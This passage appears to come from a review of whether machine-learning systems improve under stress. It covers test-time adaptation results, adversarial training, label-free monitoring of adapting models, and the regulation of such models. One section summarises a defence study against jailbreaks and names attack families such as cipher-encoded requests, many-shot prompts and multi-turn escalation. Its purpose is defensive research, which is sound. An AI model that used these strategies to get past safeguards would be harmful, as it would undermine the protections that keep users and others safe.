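In a separate run on ImageNet-C, block masking kept adapting through all 15 corruptions in order, including the five that the other test held back. On the four of those five other than contrast, its average error was about 30%, compared with 37.5% for the frozen model. Most of the benefit on a given corruption comes from seeing images with that corruption, and comparatively little from earlier experience with others.

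Hiding scattered pixels ruined the model, as did deleting fine patterns, which left it wrong on 95.1% of the unseen images. Doloriel and colleagues suggest that masking a block removes one region but leaves the rest intact, whereas blur has already removed much of the fine detail, so deleting what is left makes the masked copy nearly useless for training. They present this explanation as qualitative and do not claim to have proved it.

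The same study also ran ten passes through all 15 corruptions. With block masking, error fell steadily from 37.4% on the first pass to 33.3% on the tenth. With deletion of coarse patterns, error fell from 43.6% on the first pass to 42.7% on the second, which looked like learning from experience, but it was 91.7% on the tenth. The second model's results also varied greatly between its three runs in the later passes, so one good run would have been weak evidence of stability.

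### Faster learning, weaker transfer

Han and colleagues ran the same kind of transfer test with their ranked entropy method at two step sizes. They also trained a model on the ten corruptions with correct labels, as an upper limit on what adaptation could achieve. The last column is again an average computed from their figures.

| Model | Ten corruptions it adapted to | Five unseen corruptions | Unseen, without contrast |
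|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 58.8% | 49.9% | 39.5% |
| Ranked entropy, slow | 45.4% | 41.4% | 35.1% |
| Ranked entropy, fast | 42.1% | 44.9% | 39.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 38.2% | 44.7% | 38.2% |

Fast adaptation did better than slow adaptation on corruptions the model had already been exposed to, but worse on unseen ones. Without contrast, fast adaptation's gain on unseen corruptions almost disappeared, while slow adaptation kept a gain of 4.4 points. That gain is modest, but it is one of the better signs that exposure to unlabelled data can produce general improvement.

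Surprisingly, the model adapted with correct labels (bottom row) had the lowest error on familiar corruptions, but on the unseen set as a whole it did no better than fast label-free adaptation and much worse than slow adaptation. It specialised even though its training signal was perfect, so an unreliable signal does not fully explain why adaptation fails to generalise. A smaller step size might have helped this model too. Han and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between adaptability and generalisation, and they regard specialising in the current conditions as a large part of adaptation's purpose. An operator who wants good results in today's fog would choose different settings from one who wants a camera ready for any conditions.

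*Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports smaller effects. It measures forward transfer, which is how much earlier corruptions help a method handle the current one. The paper's own method scored 0.58% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.19% on CIFAR-100-C. CoTTA did better, with 1.52% on CIFAR-100-C and 1.29% on a small version of ImageNet. Most other methods had negative scores, meaning that earlier corruptions made them perform worse on the current one. Gains this small could easily disappear if the corruptions came in a different order.

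### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most direct attempt to make a network stronger by attacking it. For each labelled image x with correct label y, software searches for the small alteration δ that does most harm, and the network then learns from the altered image with its correct label. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ; x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

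where L is the loss and ε limits the size of the alteration.

Training a network against one disturbance can make it slightly more robust to that disturbance but slightly less robust to another. Suppose the camera's network scores a truck as z = 2a + b, where a and b are two features and a positive score means "truck". One truck has a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, so z = 1.3. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.4 reduces them to 0.1 and −0.1, and the score falls to 0.1. One gradient step on this altered truck, with step size 1, changes the weights from 2 and 1 to about 2.05 and 0.95. The same attack now leaves a score of 0.11, so the network is slightly harder to fool. But because it now relies less on b, it does slightly worse if mud on the lens hides a completely, scoring the original truck 0.29 instead of 0.30.

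Training real networks also covers only alterations within the limit ε. It offers no guarantee for larger alterations or for other kinds of change, such as rotation or snowfall. Correct labels give the network good information for correcting its errors, but only on the attacks used in training.

The longer record of defences is discouraging. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) points out that in computer vision, attackers have often broken new defences with well-tuned versions of older attacks. It also quotes a researcher who says that a decade of work and thousands of papers have brought "limited progress". The same may be happening with language models. One advanced defence, which changes a model's internal features to block harmful answers, was broken by public attacks within hours of its release.

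Milder disturbances have produced better transfer. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, training on distorted photographs cut error on artistic renditions by nearly 11 percentage points. The networks had not trained on cartoons or embroidery, so this is close to a positive exposure gain, with the standard network as the undisturbed copy. The match is inexact because distorted copies can also enlarge the training set. The same approach did little to reduce error on foreign shop fronts. Training on varied distortions can evidently prepare a network for some unfamiliar changes, but no simple rule predicts which ones.

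### People who write difficult examples

Another approach is to have people find a model's weaknesses. Adversarial NLI is a test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People built the test in rounds, writing new examples each time that were meant to defeat the model. The Dynabench platform uses such examples to continually assess and improve models. This approach provides good corrective information because a person who catches a mistake can also supply the right answer.

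Jin and Lee regard both as only partial examples of antifragility, as they do red-teaming.

Whether a model has become stronger in general depends on which examples the testers use. Suppose people fool a model in 30 of 100 attempts. Its developers train it on those failures, and the new model gets only 5 of the 30 wrong. This shows that the developers repaired known faults. If people then make 100 fresh attempts and succeed in 29, the model has gained almost nothing in general. If they succeed in 12, it has gained a lot, provided that they are as skilled and try as hard as before. (All these numbers are invented.)

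### Learning from one jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful information it was trained to refuse. Peng and colleagues start from the assumption that developers cannot block every jailbreak in advance, and ask how quickly a system can learn from the first few that succeed. Their best method places a second model, called a guard, in front of the main one. The guard reads each prompt and decides whether to let it through. It learns as follows:

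1. Someone observes one successful jailbreak that uses a certain strategy.
2. Another language model summarises the strategy and writes imitations of the example, each aimed at a different harmful request. The researchers generated 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The guard trains on the observed jailbreak, the imitations and a collection of harmless questions from real users.
4. The developers set the guard's threshold so that the system refuses harmless questions about as often as it did before.

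Six strategies were tested on three language models. One writes a harmful request in code, another fills the prompt with many examples of a model giving harmful answers, and a third moves a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns.

For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that the guard had never seen. They used Morse code as the variant for attacks written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or in numerical character codes. For attacks that hid a request in a table or a computer script, the variant hid it in a paragraph. These variants imitate an attacker who adjusts a method after developers block it.

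After training on one example of each attack strategy, the guard reduced the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% on average, and the success rate of variants by 93.6%. If 1,000 attacks of each type had succeeded before, about 4 ordinary attacks and 64 variants would succeed afterwards. This is one of the strongest cases of a system that benefits from attack, because the improvement is large and extends beyond the exact attacks in the training data.

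How far this robustness extends depends on the learner. Peng and colleagues also tried a defence that learned from the same failures but used regular expressions, which are rules that match patterns of characters. It too cut the success of ordinary attacks more than 15-fold after a single example, but it did much worse on the variants, presumably because the pattern of characters changes even when the strategy doesn't.

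Most of the guard's training data came from imitations rather than observed attacks. The number of imitations mattered greatly, while a more capable imitator brought only modest gains overall. The original jailbreak is therefore useful mainly for identifying which kind of attack to prepare for, and the system then generates a much larger set of examples for the guard to train on.

Every variant belonged to one of the six observed families, so the guard was never tested on an entirely new strategy. A stricter test would train the guard on five strategies and attack it with the sixth. It would also include a second guard trained on the same number of harmless questions and plain harmful requests, but no jailbreaks. This comparison matters because practice with ordinary user questions may explain part of the low refusal rate. Peng and colleagues say the original guard had probably not trained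 on such questions before.

The method also relies on someone noticing that an attack has succeeded. The guard cannot learn from a jailbreak that no one detects, and it learns from a detected one only after the attack has worked at least once. In the experiment, a large language model judged which answers were harmful. The researchers assume that a developer could make the same judgement after the answer has been sent, though not while the model is writing it.

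### Attackers and defenders that learn together

A developer can also automate both attack and defense by training a model for each, with each model learning from the other's successes. Sun, Wang and colleagues propose something similar in a position paper, but a proposal does not show that a system trained this way becomes harder to attack.

A defender's score against its training partner can rise without making it more robust to other attackers, because it may have learned only that partner's habits. The pair can also cycle. The defender learns to block coded requests, the attacker switches to long conversations, and by the time the defender has learned to block those, it no longer blocks coded requests. An experimenter could check for both problems by testing the latest defender against every earlier attacker, and then against people who had no part in the training. Training also depends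 on a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and the attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Robots and traffic

Domain randomisation exposes a robot to random changes in colour, lighting, friction or weight during simulated training, so that the real world will be like one more variation. Jin and Lee cite early work on such simulations as a safe way to let a system fail and learn. The robot gets reliable corrective feedback because the simulator can always check whether the robot completed the task.

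In Hansen and colleagues' cube-pushing tests, however, the policy trained in randomised simulation did no better than the ordinary fixed policy on the patterned tablecloth or under moving lights. The sample is small and the experiment was designed to test adaptation, so the result is weak evidence about randomised simulation in general.

The evidence on speed of learning is more encouraging. Jin and Lee cite theoretical and experimental work by Khattar and others in 2023, in which exposure to a wider range of scenarios could speed up safe adaptation to new environments. Adapting faster is different from resisting the disturbance. For example, a robot exposed to more scenarios might fail as badly as another robot when it first meets ice, but recover in 5 attempts instead of 20.

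Control engineers also use the word "antifragile". *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites 2023 work by Axenie and Saveriano as a sign of interest in robotics, and Axenie and other collaborators have applied the word to traffic control. It is especially important in this field to check which definition is being used. For example, average delays under a traffic controller might be 10 minutes with one blocked road, 14 with two and 17 with three. Each additional blockage adds less delay than the last, and a definition based on the shape of the response, such as the one Jin uses for regret, could count this in the controller's favour. But a controller with fixed rules could produce the same figures every day for a year without learning anything.

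### Weights that a network does better without

Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, apply the word to the individual weights inside a network. They put a trained network under what they call internal stress by setting some of its weights to zero:

filtered weights = B ⊙ θ,

where θ is the list of weights, B is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. A threshold determines which weights to remove, and the researchers raise it in steps until the network fails. They also apply external stress, using a simple attack that alters every image in one step to raise the network's loss. They did this to four kinds of network, including ResNet-50, on three sets of images.

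At each threshold, the researchers compare the filtered network's accuracy with a baseline. Weights are fragile if removing them lowers accuracy below the baseline, robust if removing them makes no difference, and antifragile if removing them raises accuracy above it. The researchers calculate separate scores for ordinary images, attacked images and the difference between the two.

Removing more weights can lower the baseline, since a network with no weights left cannot match a complete one. Suppose the complete network is 70% accurate, the baseline for removing a fifth of its weights is 60%, and the filtered network scores 66%. The removed weights would count as antifragile because 66% is above the baseline, even though the network was more accurate with them.

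In the simplest cases, an antifragile weight in this sense is one whose removal improves the network's performance. Identifying such weights is useful, and researchers using related methods to shrink networks had already found that removing weights can improve accuracy. But this isn't improvement after exposure, because the network learns nothing between the stress and the test. Pravin and colleagues remove some weights and record the accuracy, and they could then put the weights back and have exactly the original network. They describe their usage as in line with Taleb and Douady's, although that definition concerns how large gains and losses respond to variability, not the removal of parts.

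Their final experiment comes closer because the network itself changes and improves. They retrained only the robust and antifragile weights, leaving alone the fragile ones that the network depends on, and report that ResNet and ShuffleNet models became more accurate on attacked images. The stress test identifies which weights to train, but the improvement comes from the training. Retraining an equal number of randomly chosen weights on the same data would show how much the stress test contributes. The study uses only one type of attack, so it cannot establish whether the gain extends to others.

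*Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to policies that choose actions, measuring total reward instead of classification accuracy. It reports similar patterns of fragility. The same reservation applies, since a policy that earns more reward after losing some weights has not learned from losing them.

### The cases compared

The evidence for gains is strongest for systems that learn from identified failures paired with correct answers. These gains are largest on cases that closely resemble those failures. Good labels alone are not enough, as Han and colleagues' labelled model illustrates. Variety in the training and the kind of learner also seem to matter. Changes in the table are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

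| Case | Better after exposure? | Better on new disturbances? | Source of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID with selective resets (Lim and colleagues) | Yes on corruptions (+7.3), barely on styles (+0.2) | No result | The model's own predictions |
| Block masking (Doloriel and colleagues) | Yes, +4.1 over ten passes | +8.2, but only +1.6 without contrast | Its own predictions for less masked copies |
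| Slow ranked entropy (Han and colleagues) | Yes, +13.4 | +8.5, or +4.4 without contrast | Its own predictions, as above |
| Training on corruptions with labels (Han and colleagues) | Yes, +20.6 | +5.2, or +1.4 without contrast | Correct labels |
| Harmful prompts in test-time reinforcement learning | Usually safer, with less accurate mathematics | Only on prompts of the same kind | A majority of its own answers |
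| Training on distorted photographs | Yes | +10.7 on renditions, little on foreign shop fronts | Correct labels |
| Adversarial training | Its aim, for attacks within the set limit | No guarantee outside the limit | Correct labels |
| Adversarial NLI and Dynabench | Their aim | Only a fresh round of attempts can show it | People who find and label mistakes |
| Rapid response to jailbreaks (Peng and colleagues) | Yes, 99.6% fewer successful attacks | 93.6% fewer for variants, untested on new strategies | A judge of harmful answers, plus generated imitations |
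| Attackers and defenders that learn together | A proposal | A proposal | The opponent's successes and a judge |
| Randomised simulation | Its aim | No advantage in one small robot test | The simulator's reward |
| Selective retraining of weights (Pravin and colleagues) | Yes, on one type of attack | No result | Further training, guided by the stress test |

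## How can a model that changes after testing be monitored and approved?

Most of the systems that learned from failure had correct labels, a judge or a simulator's reward to identify their mistakes. A roadside camera that adapts to fog has none of these. Suppose its makers measured 90% accuracy before installing it. After a week of updates, its predictions come from weights nobody has tested, and there are no labels to show whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

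The operator may want to know whether accuracy is still acceptable, or whether adapting the model works better than leaving it alone. The answers can differ. For example, if adaptation raises accuracy in fog from 60% to 75% but the road authority requires 85%, the adapted model is better but still unfit for use. Most label-free monitors check only whether accuracy is acceptable.

### Tracking error without labels

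*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tracks the average error over the stream so far, using the error of whichever version of the model was in use at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when this average exceeds the source model's error on its original kind of data by more than a chosen tolerance. If the camera gets 10% of clear-weather images wrong and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm is raised when the average error goes above 15%.

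Even with labels, checking this repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. An operator who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate once on each of 100 independent samples has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. The risk rises more slowly when the operator keeps checking a single growing average, but it still rises. The monitor therefore uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, contain the true average at every step. The operator can then check after every batch without weakening the guarantee.

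The alarm sounds when the lower end of this sequence passes an upper estimate of the source error plus the tolerance. In their experiments, Schirmer and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 20% over the whole stream, which many operators would find high. The upper estimate also adds a margin. By the paper's formula, 1,000 labelled calibration images add about 6 points, so the camera's lower bound would have to pass 21%, not 15%. (The paper reports that 100 calibration images worked almost as well, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, since the margin would grow to 19 points.)

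Without labels, the monitor uses uncertainty in place of error. It flags an image when one minus the probability of the top class exceeds a threshold. As shares of all images,

error = flagged − (flagged but right) + (not flagged but wrong).

The first term needs no labels. The monitor replaces the second with the share of calibration images that the source model got right but the monitor flagged, and it drops the third. If the monitor flags 40% of foggy images and needlessly flagged 5% of calibration images, the estimated error is at least 35%.

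This lower bound is valid if the rate of needless flags in use, averaged over the stream, is no higher than the rate of needless flags in calibration plus the average rate of missed errors in use. Suppose 10% of foggy images are needless flags and 8% are missed errors. The true error is then 38%, so the bound of 35% holds. If only 1% are missed errors, the true error is 31%, and the same bound could cause a false alarm. Checking this condition requires labels from the stream.

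The condition protects against false alarms but not missed alarms. A model that is confident in its wrong answers triggers few flags, so the bound can stay low while the error rises. To limit this, the method reruns each adapted version on the calibration images and chooses the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers on them. With batches of 64 images, the model must process about 16 times as many calibration images as new ones at each update.

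On heavily noised ImageNet-C images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method that Schirmer and colleagues tested in their main comparison. It also detected a rise in error on yearbook portraits. It correctly raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite photographs where error rose but stayed below the limit. Averaging the model's uncertainty instead missed the rise on the portraits for every method.

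The monitor also detected a collapse that the researchers induced by running Tent with a very high learning rate. Recalibration probably helped, because a model that puts every image in one class fails on the calibration images too. A model that still works in clear weather but makes confident mistakes in fog would be harder to catch. Uncertainty was a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer. For those, the distance from an image's features to the nearest class prototype worked better.

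Late failures take longer to detect because the monitor averages over the whole stream. If the camera has a 10% error rate for 9,000 steps and then jumps to 90%, the true average error rate does not reach 15% for another 600 steps. The guarantee also assumes independent inputs, but successive video frames are not independent. An alarm in fog does not show whether the source model would do any better there, because the limit is based on that model's performance in its original conditions.

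### Betting on confidence

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces POEM, a method that combines monitoring and adaptation. Before deployment, POEM records the entropies of the source model's predictions on unlabelled images from the original conditions. In use, it converts each new entropy into its rank u among the recorded ones, so u = 0.9 means the new entropy is higher than 90% of them. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

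The method then bets imaginary money that this is not so. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by

1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where it must choose ε, between −2 and 2, before seeing the image. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If fog raises every entropy to the 90th percentile and ε is 1, each image multiplies wealth by 1.4, and it passes 20 after nine images. This test looks only for a change in the average rank. A shift that made half the predictions much more confident and the other half much less confident could escape it.

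The same bet guides adaptation. POEM moves the entropy of each prediction towards the one whose clear-weather rank is

½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u.

With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the target rank is 0.855, so the model should become slightly more confident. With ε = −1 and u = 0.1, the target is 0.145, so the model should become less confident, a change Tent would never make. When ε is zero, the target equals the current entropy and the weights don't change.

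In tests on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with models adapting to one image at a time, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA. With a ResNet-50, POEM reached 38.9% and EATA 38.6%. On ordinary ImageNet images, POEM hardly changed the weights or the calibration, while the other methods changed the weights unnecessarily and tended to worsen calibration.

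Schirmer and colleagues point out that a change in entropy is not the same as a fall in accuracy. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class frequencies might trigger needless adaptation. A convoy of trucks could therefore set it off. POEM's monitor can also stop raising alarms while the predictions are still wrong, because POEM trains the model to restore the entropies that the monitor measures.

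A similar problem occurs in forecasting, where the correct values do eventually arrive. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a monitor that used the same errors as the adaptation method. The adapted forecaster adjusted to a lasting change within one forecast period, so its errors soon stopped showing the change. The frozen model's errors stayed high and could still have been used to detect the change later. The results suggest that a monitor should also track the errors of a model that isn't adapting.

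They also found that dependence between observations can invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 correct values. In a simulation with no harmful change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60. The camera has no labels to reuse, but its consecutive frames are similar, which could cause the same kind of problem.

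### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates accuracy directly, by running the adapted model several more times on each image with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If the answers often change, the model is probably wrong often. The rate of disagreement equals the error rate if the model is well calibrated and further assumptions about the dropout copies hold.

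This relationship doesn't hold for a collapsed model. Suppose the camera's traffic is split equally among cars, trucks and buses, but after a series of bad updates the model labels 90% of vehicles "bus" with high confidence. Dropout changes only 2% of its labels, so the simple estimate of its accuracy is 98%. Its true accuracy is at most 43%, even if every "car" and "truck" label is right.

AETTA corrects for this by multiplying the disagreement by

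(E/E_max)^(−3),

where E is the entropy of the batch's average prediction and E_max its highest possible value. If the average prediction is 90% bus, 5% truck and 5% car, E is 0.39 and E_max is 1.10, so the factor is about 22. The estimated error rises from 2% to 43%, which gives an estimated accuracy of 57%. That is still too high, but low enough to prompt an investigation.

Now suppose the camera is working properly and 90% of the passing vehicles really are buses, on their way to a football match. The model could produce the same average prediction and the same 2% disagreement. AETTA would again estimate an accuracy of 57%, because its correction assumes a normal mix of classes, but the true accuracy might be 98%.

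On a long CIFAR-100-C stream where EATA had failed, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by 4 points on average. Estimates made by comparing the model's answers before and after its latest update were off by 94. Across six adaptation methods, AETTA's average error was between 5 and 10 points, depending on the dataset and stream, though the error reached about 20 points for some combinations of method, dataset and stream. Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to trigger resets, which greatly helped failing methods but lowered the accuracy of three stable ones by about 5 to 6 points each.

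Another way to estimate accuracy is to compare many models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted the accuracy of many neural networks on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling, the points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, plotting how often pairs of networks agree on each kind of data gives almost the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data.

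For CIFAR-10-C fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239 on the rescaled axes. A network with 95% accuracy on clean images has a rescaled score of 1.645, which the line converts to 1.192, or 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.4%. Baek and colleagues report average errors of 2 points or less where the relationship holds. The relationship failed on images of cancer tissue and on wildlife photographs, but the agreement points also fit a line poorly there, and a developer can check that fit without labels.

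Adaptation can make the relationship more reliable. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that adapting the networks with Tent reduced the average estimation error on noisy CIFAR-10-C images from 12.0 to 2.3 points. On the cancer images, the line explained 97% of the variation in agreement after adaptation, up from 15%. The method also helps to choose settings, because versions of a model adapted with different step sizes and batch sizes tend to lie on the same line.

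These results provide little evidence about collapse, since Kim and colleagues avoided methods that make vision transformers collapse. The approach also needs labelled images from the original conditions and a collection of networks, so it suits a developer preparing a release better than a roadside camera with room for one network.

### Practical safeguards

An operator can run a frozen copy of the source model next to the adapted one, which requires an extra prediction for each image. The frozen copy cannot drift or collapse, and hostile inputs cannot change its weights. A sudden rise in disagreement between the two models shows that something has changed, but it does not show which model is right.

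Labelling a few images can show whether the adapted model is more accurate than the frozen one. When the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from images on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of a day's 10,000 images, and a person labels 100 of those 1,000 at random. The adapted model is right on 62, the frozen one on 23, and neither on 15. The adapted model is then about 3.9 percentage points more accurate across the whole day, with a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points. Labelling 100 images chosen at random from all 10,000 would give a margin of nearly 6 points.

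This comparison doesn't measure overall accuracy, because both models could be wrong on many of the images where they agree. To measure overall accuracy, the operator needs labels on a random sample of all the images from current conditions. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on labelled source images revealed failed adaptation but greatly overestimated the accuracy of models that were still working. Daily labels also arrive too late to stop a failure that takes minutes.

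Limiting how far the weights may move can prevent extreme drift, but it doesn't guarantee acceptable predictions or correct errors from poor normalisation statistics. It can also keep the weights close to those of a poor reference model. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that many methods keep pulling the adapted weights towards the source model at full strength even on CCC-Hard, where that model is almost always wrong. Its method weakens the pull when the source model's predictions have high entropy, so a source model that is confidently wrong would presumably keep its influence.

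Logs let an investigator find which version made a particular prediction. If only a ResNet-50's normalisation layers adapt, a copy of the adapted weights takes about 0.2 megabytes, so saving one every minute would take about 300 megabytes a day. Rolling back to an earlier copy is then quick, but a person or an automated check first has to notice the problem and identify a copy from before it began. Rolling back also doesn't correct the camera's earlier misclassifications of trucks.

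Some production systems already roll changes back automatically. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes gradually withdrawing input features from models in use. Engineers test each change beforehand, limit its scope and speed, and set thresholds that trigger a pause or reversal. Test-time adaptation is harder to control because engineers choose only the rule that produces the changes, rather than choosing each change in advance.

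### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15 requires their developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any that remain. A model that trains on its own predictions creates a closely related loop, except that its outputs influence its weights directly. Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

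Article 43 requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

Episodic adaptation should fit this exception most easily. If the camera starts from the same weights for every image and fixes its random choices, the same image always produces the same answer. An assessor can therefore test the source model and its adaptation rule as one unchanging system. Online adaptation is harder to assess because the answer also depends on every earlier image. The provider could specify the algorithm, the weights it may change, a maximum distance from the source weights and a reset schedule. But the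 exception applies only if changes in performance are predetermined too, and a provider that can't measure accuracy on the new inputs would struggle to show that performance had stayed within the stated range. Unrestricted continual adaptation therefore seems to fit the exception poorly.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Omnibus amended the 2024 text, so providers need to check the consolidated version. The listed uses include safety components used to manage road traffic. A camera that helps control signals for safety could qualify, while one that only counts vehicles for planners probably would not.

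### Medical devices, aircraft and trains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a maker of X-ray software could plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and release the update only if it passes a specified test. The maker would not need a new submission for the update if it followed the plan.

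The FDA's 2024 guidance covers both automatic updates and those made by people, so it does not rule out adaptation in principle. But a model that updates after every batch produces a new version each time, with no labels to show that it meets the required standard. The software could adapt a separate copy, test it on stored labelled images and put it into use only if it passed. This would catch a general collapse in performance, but if the stored images came from the old scanner, the test would not show whether the update had improved results on the new one. Adding labelled images from the new scanner would fix this, but the process would then resemble ordinary retraining and release more than test-time adaptation.

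Aviation and rail engineers have been more cautious. For *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) brought together specialists from companies including Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. They analysed only models that finish learning before the system enters service, a restriction they considered reasonable and pragmatic for certification. The working group chose this scope for its own analysis, and it is not a legal ban, but it excludes every method that learns from data acquired in operation.

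Certifying even a fixed model raises several problems, including how to specify what it should do, show that its training data are representative and verify its behaviour. Delseny and colleagues note that a learned component's behaviour depends largely on data, whereas conventional software's behaviour depends on its instructions. With test-time adaptation, some of those data do not yet exist when the certifier examines the system.

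A developer working under such rules could instead prepare several fixed models, perhaps one each for clear weather, fog and snow, and have the certifier examine all of them along with the rule for switching. The camera would then use only tested models as the weather changed, but it would have no model for conditions the developer had not anticipated.
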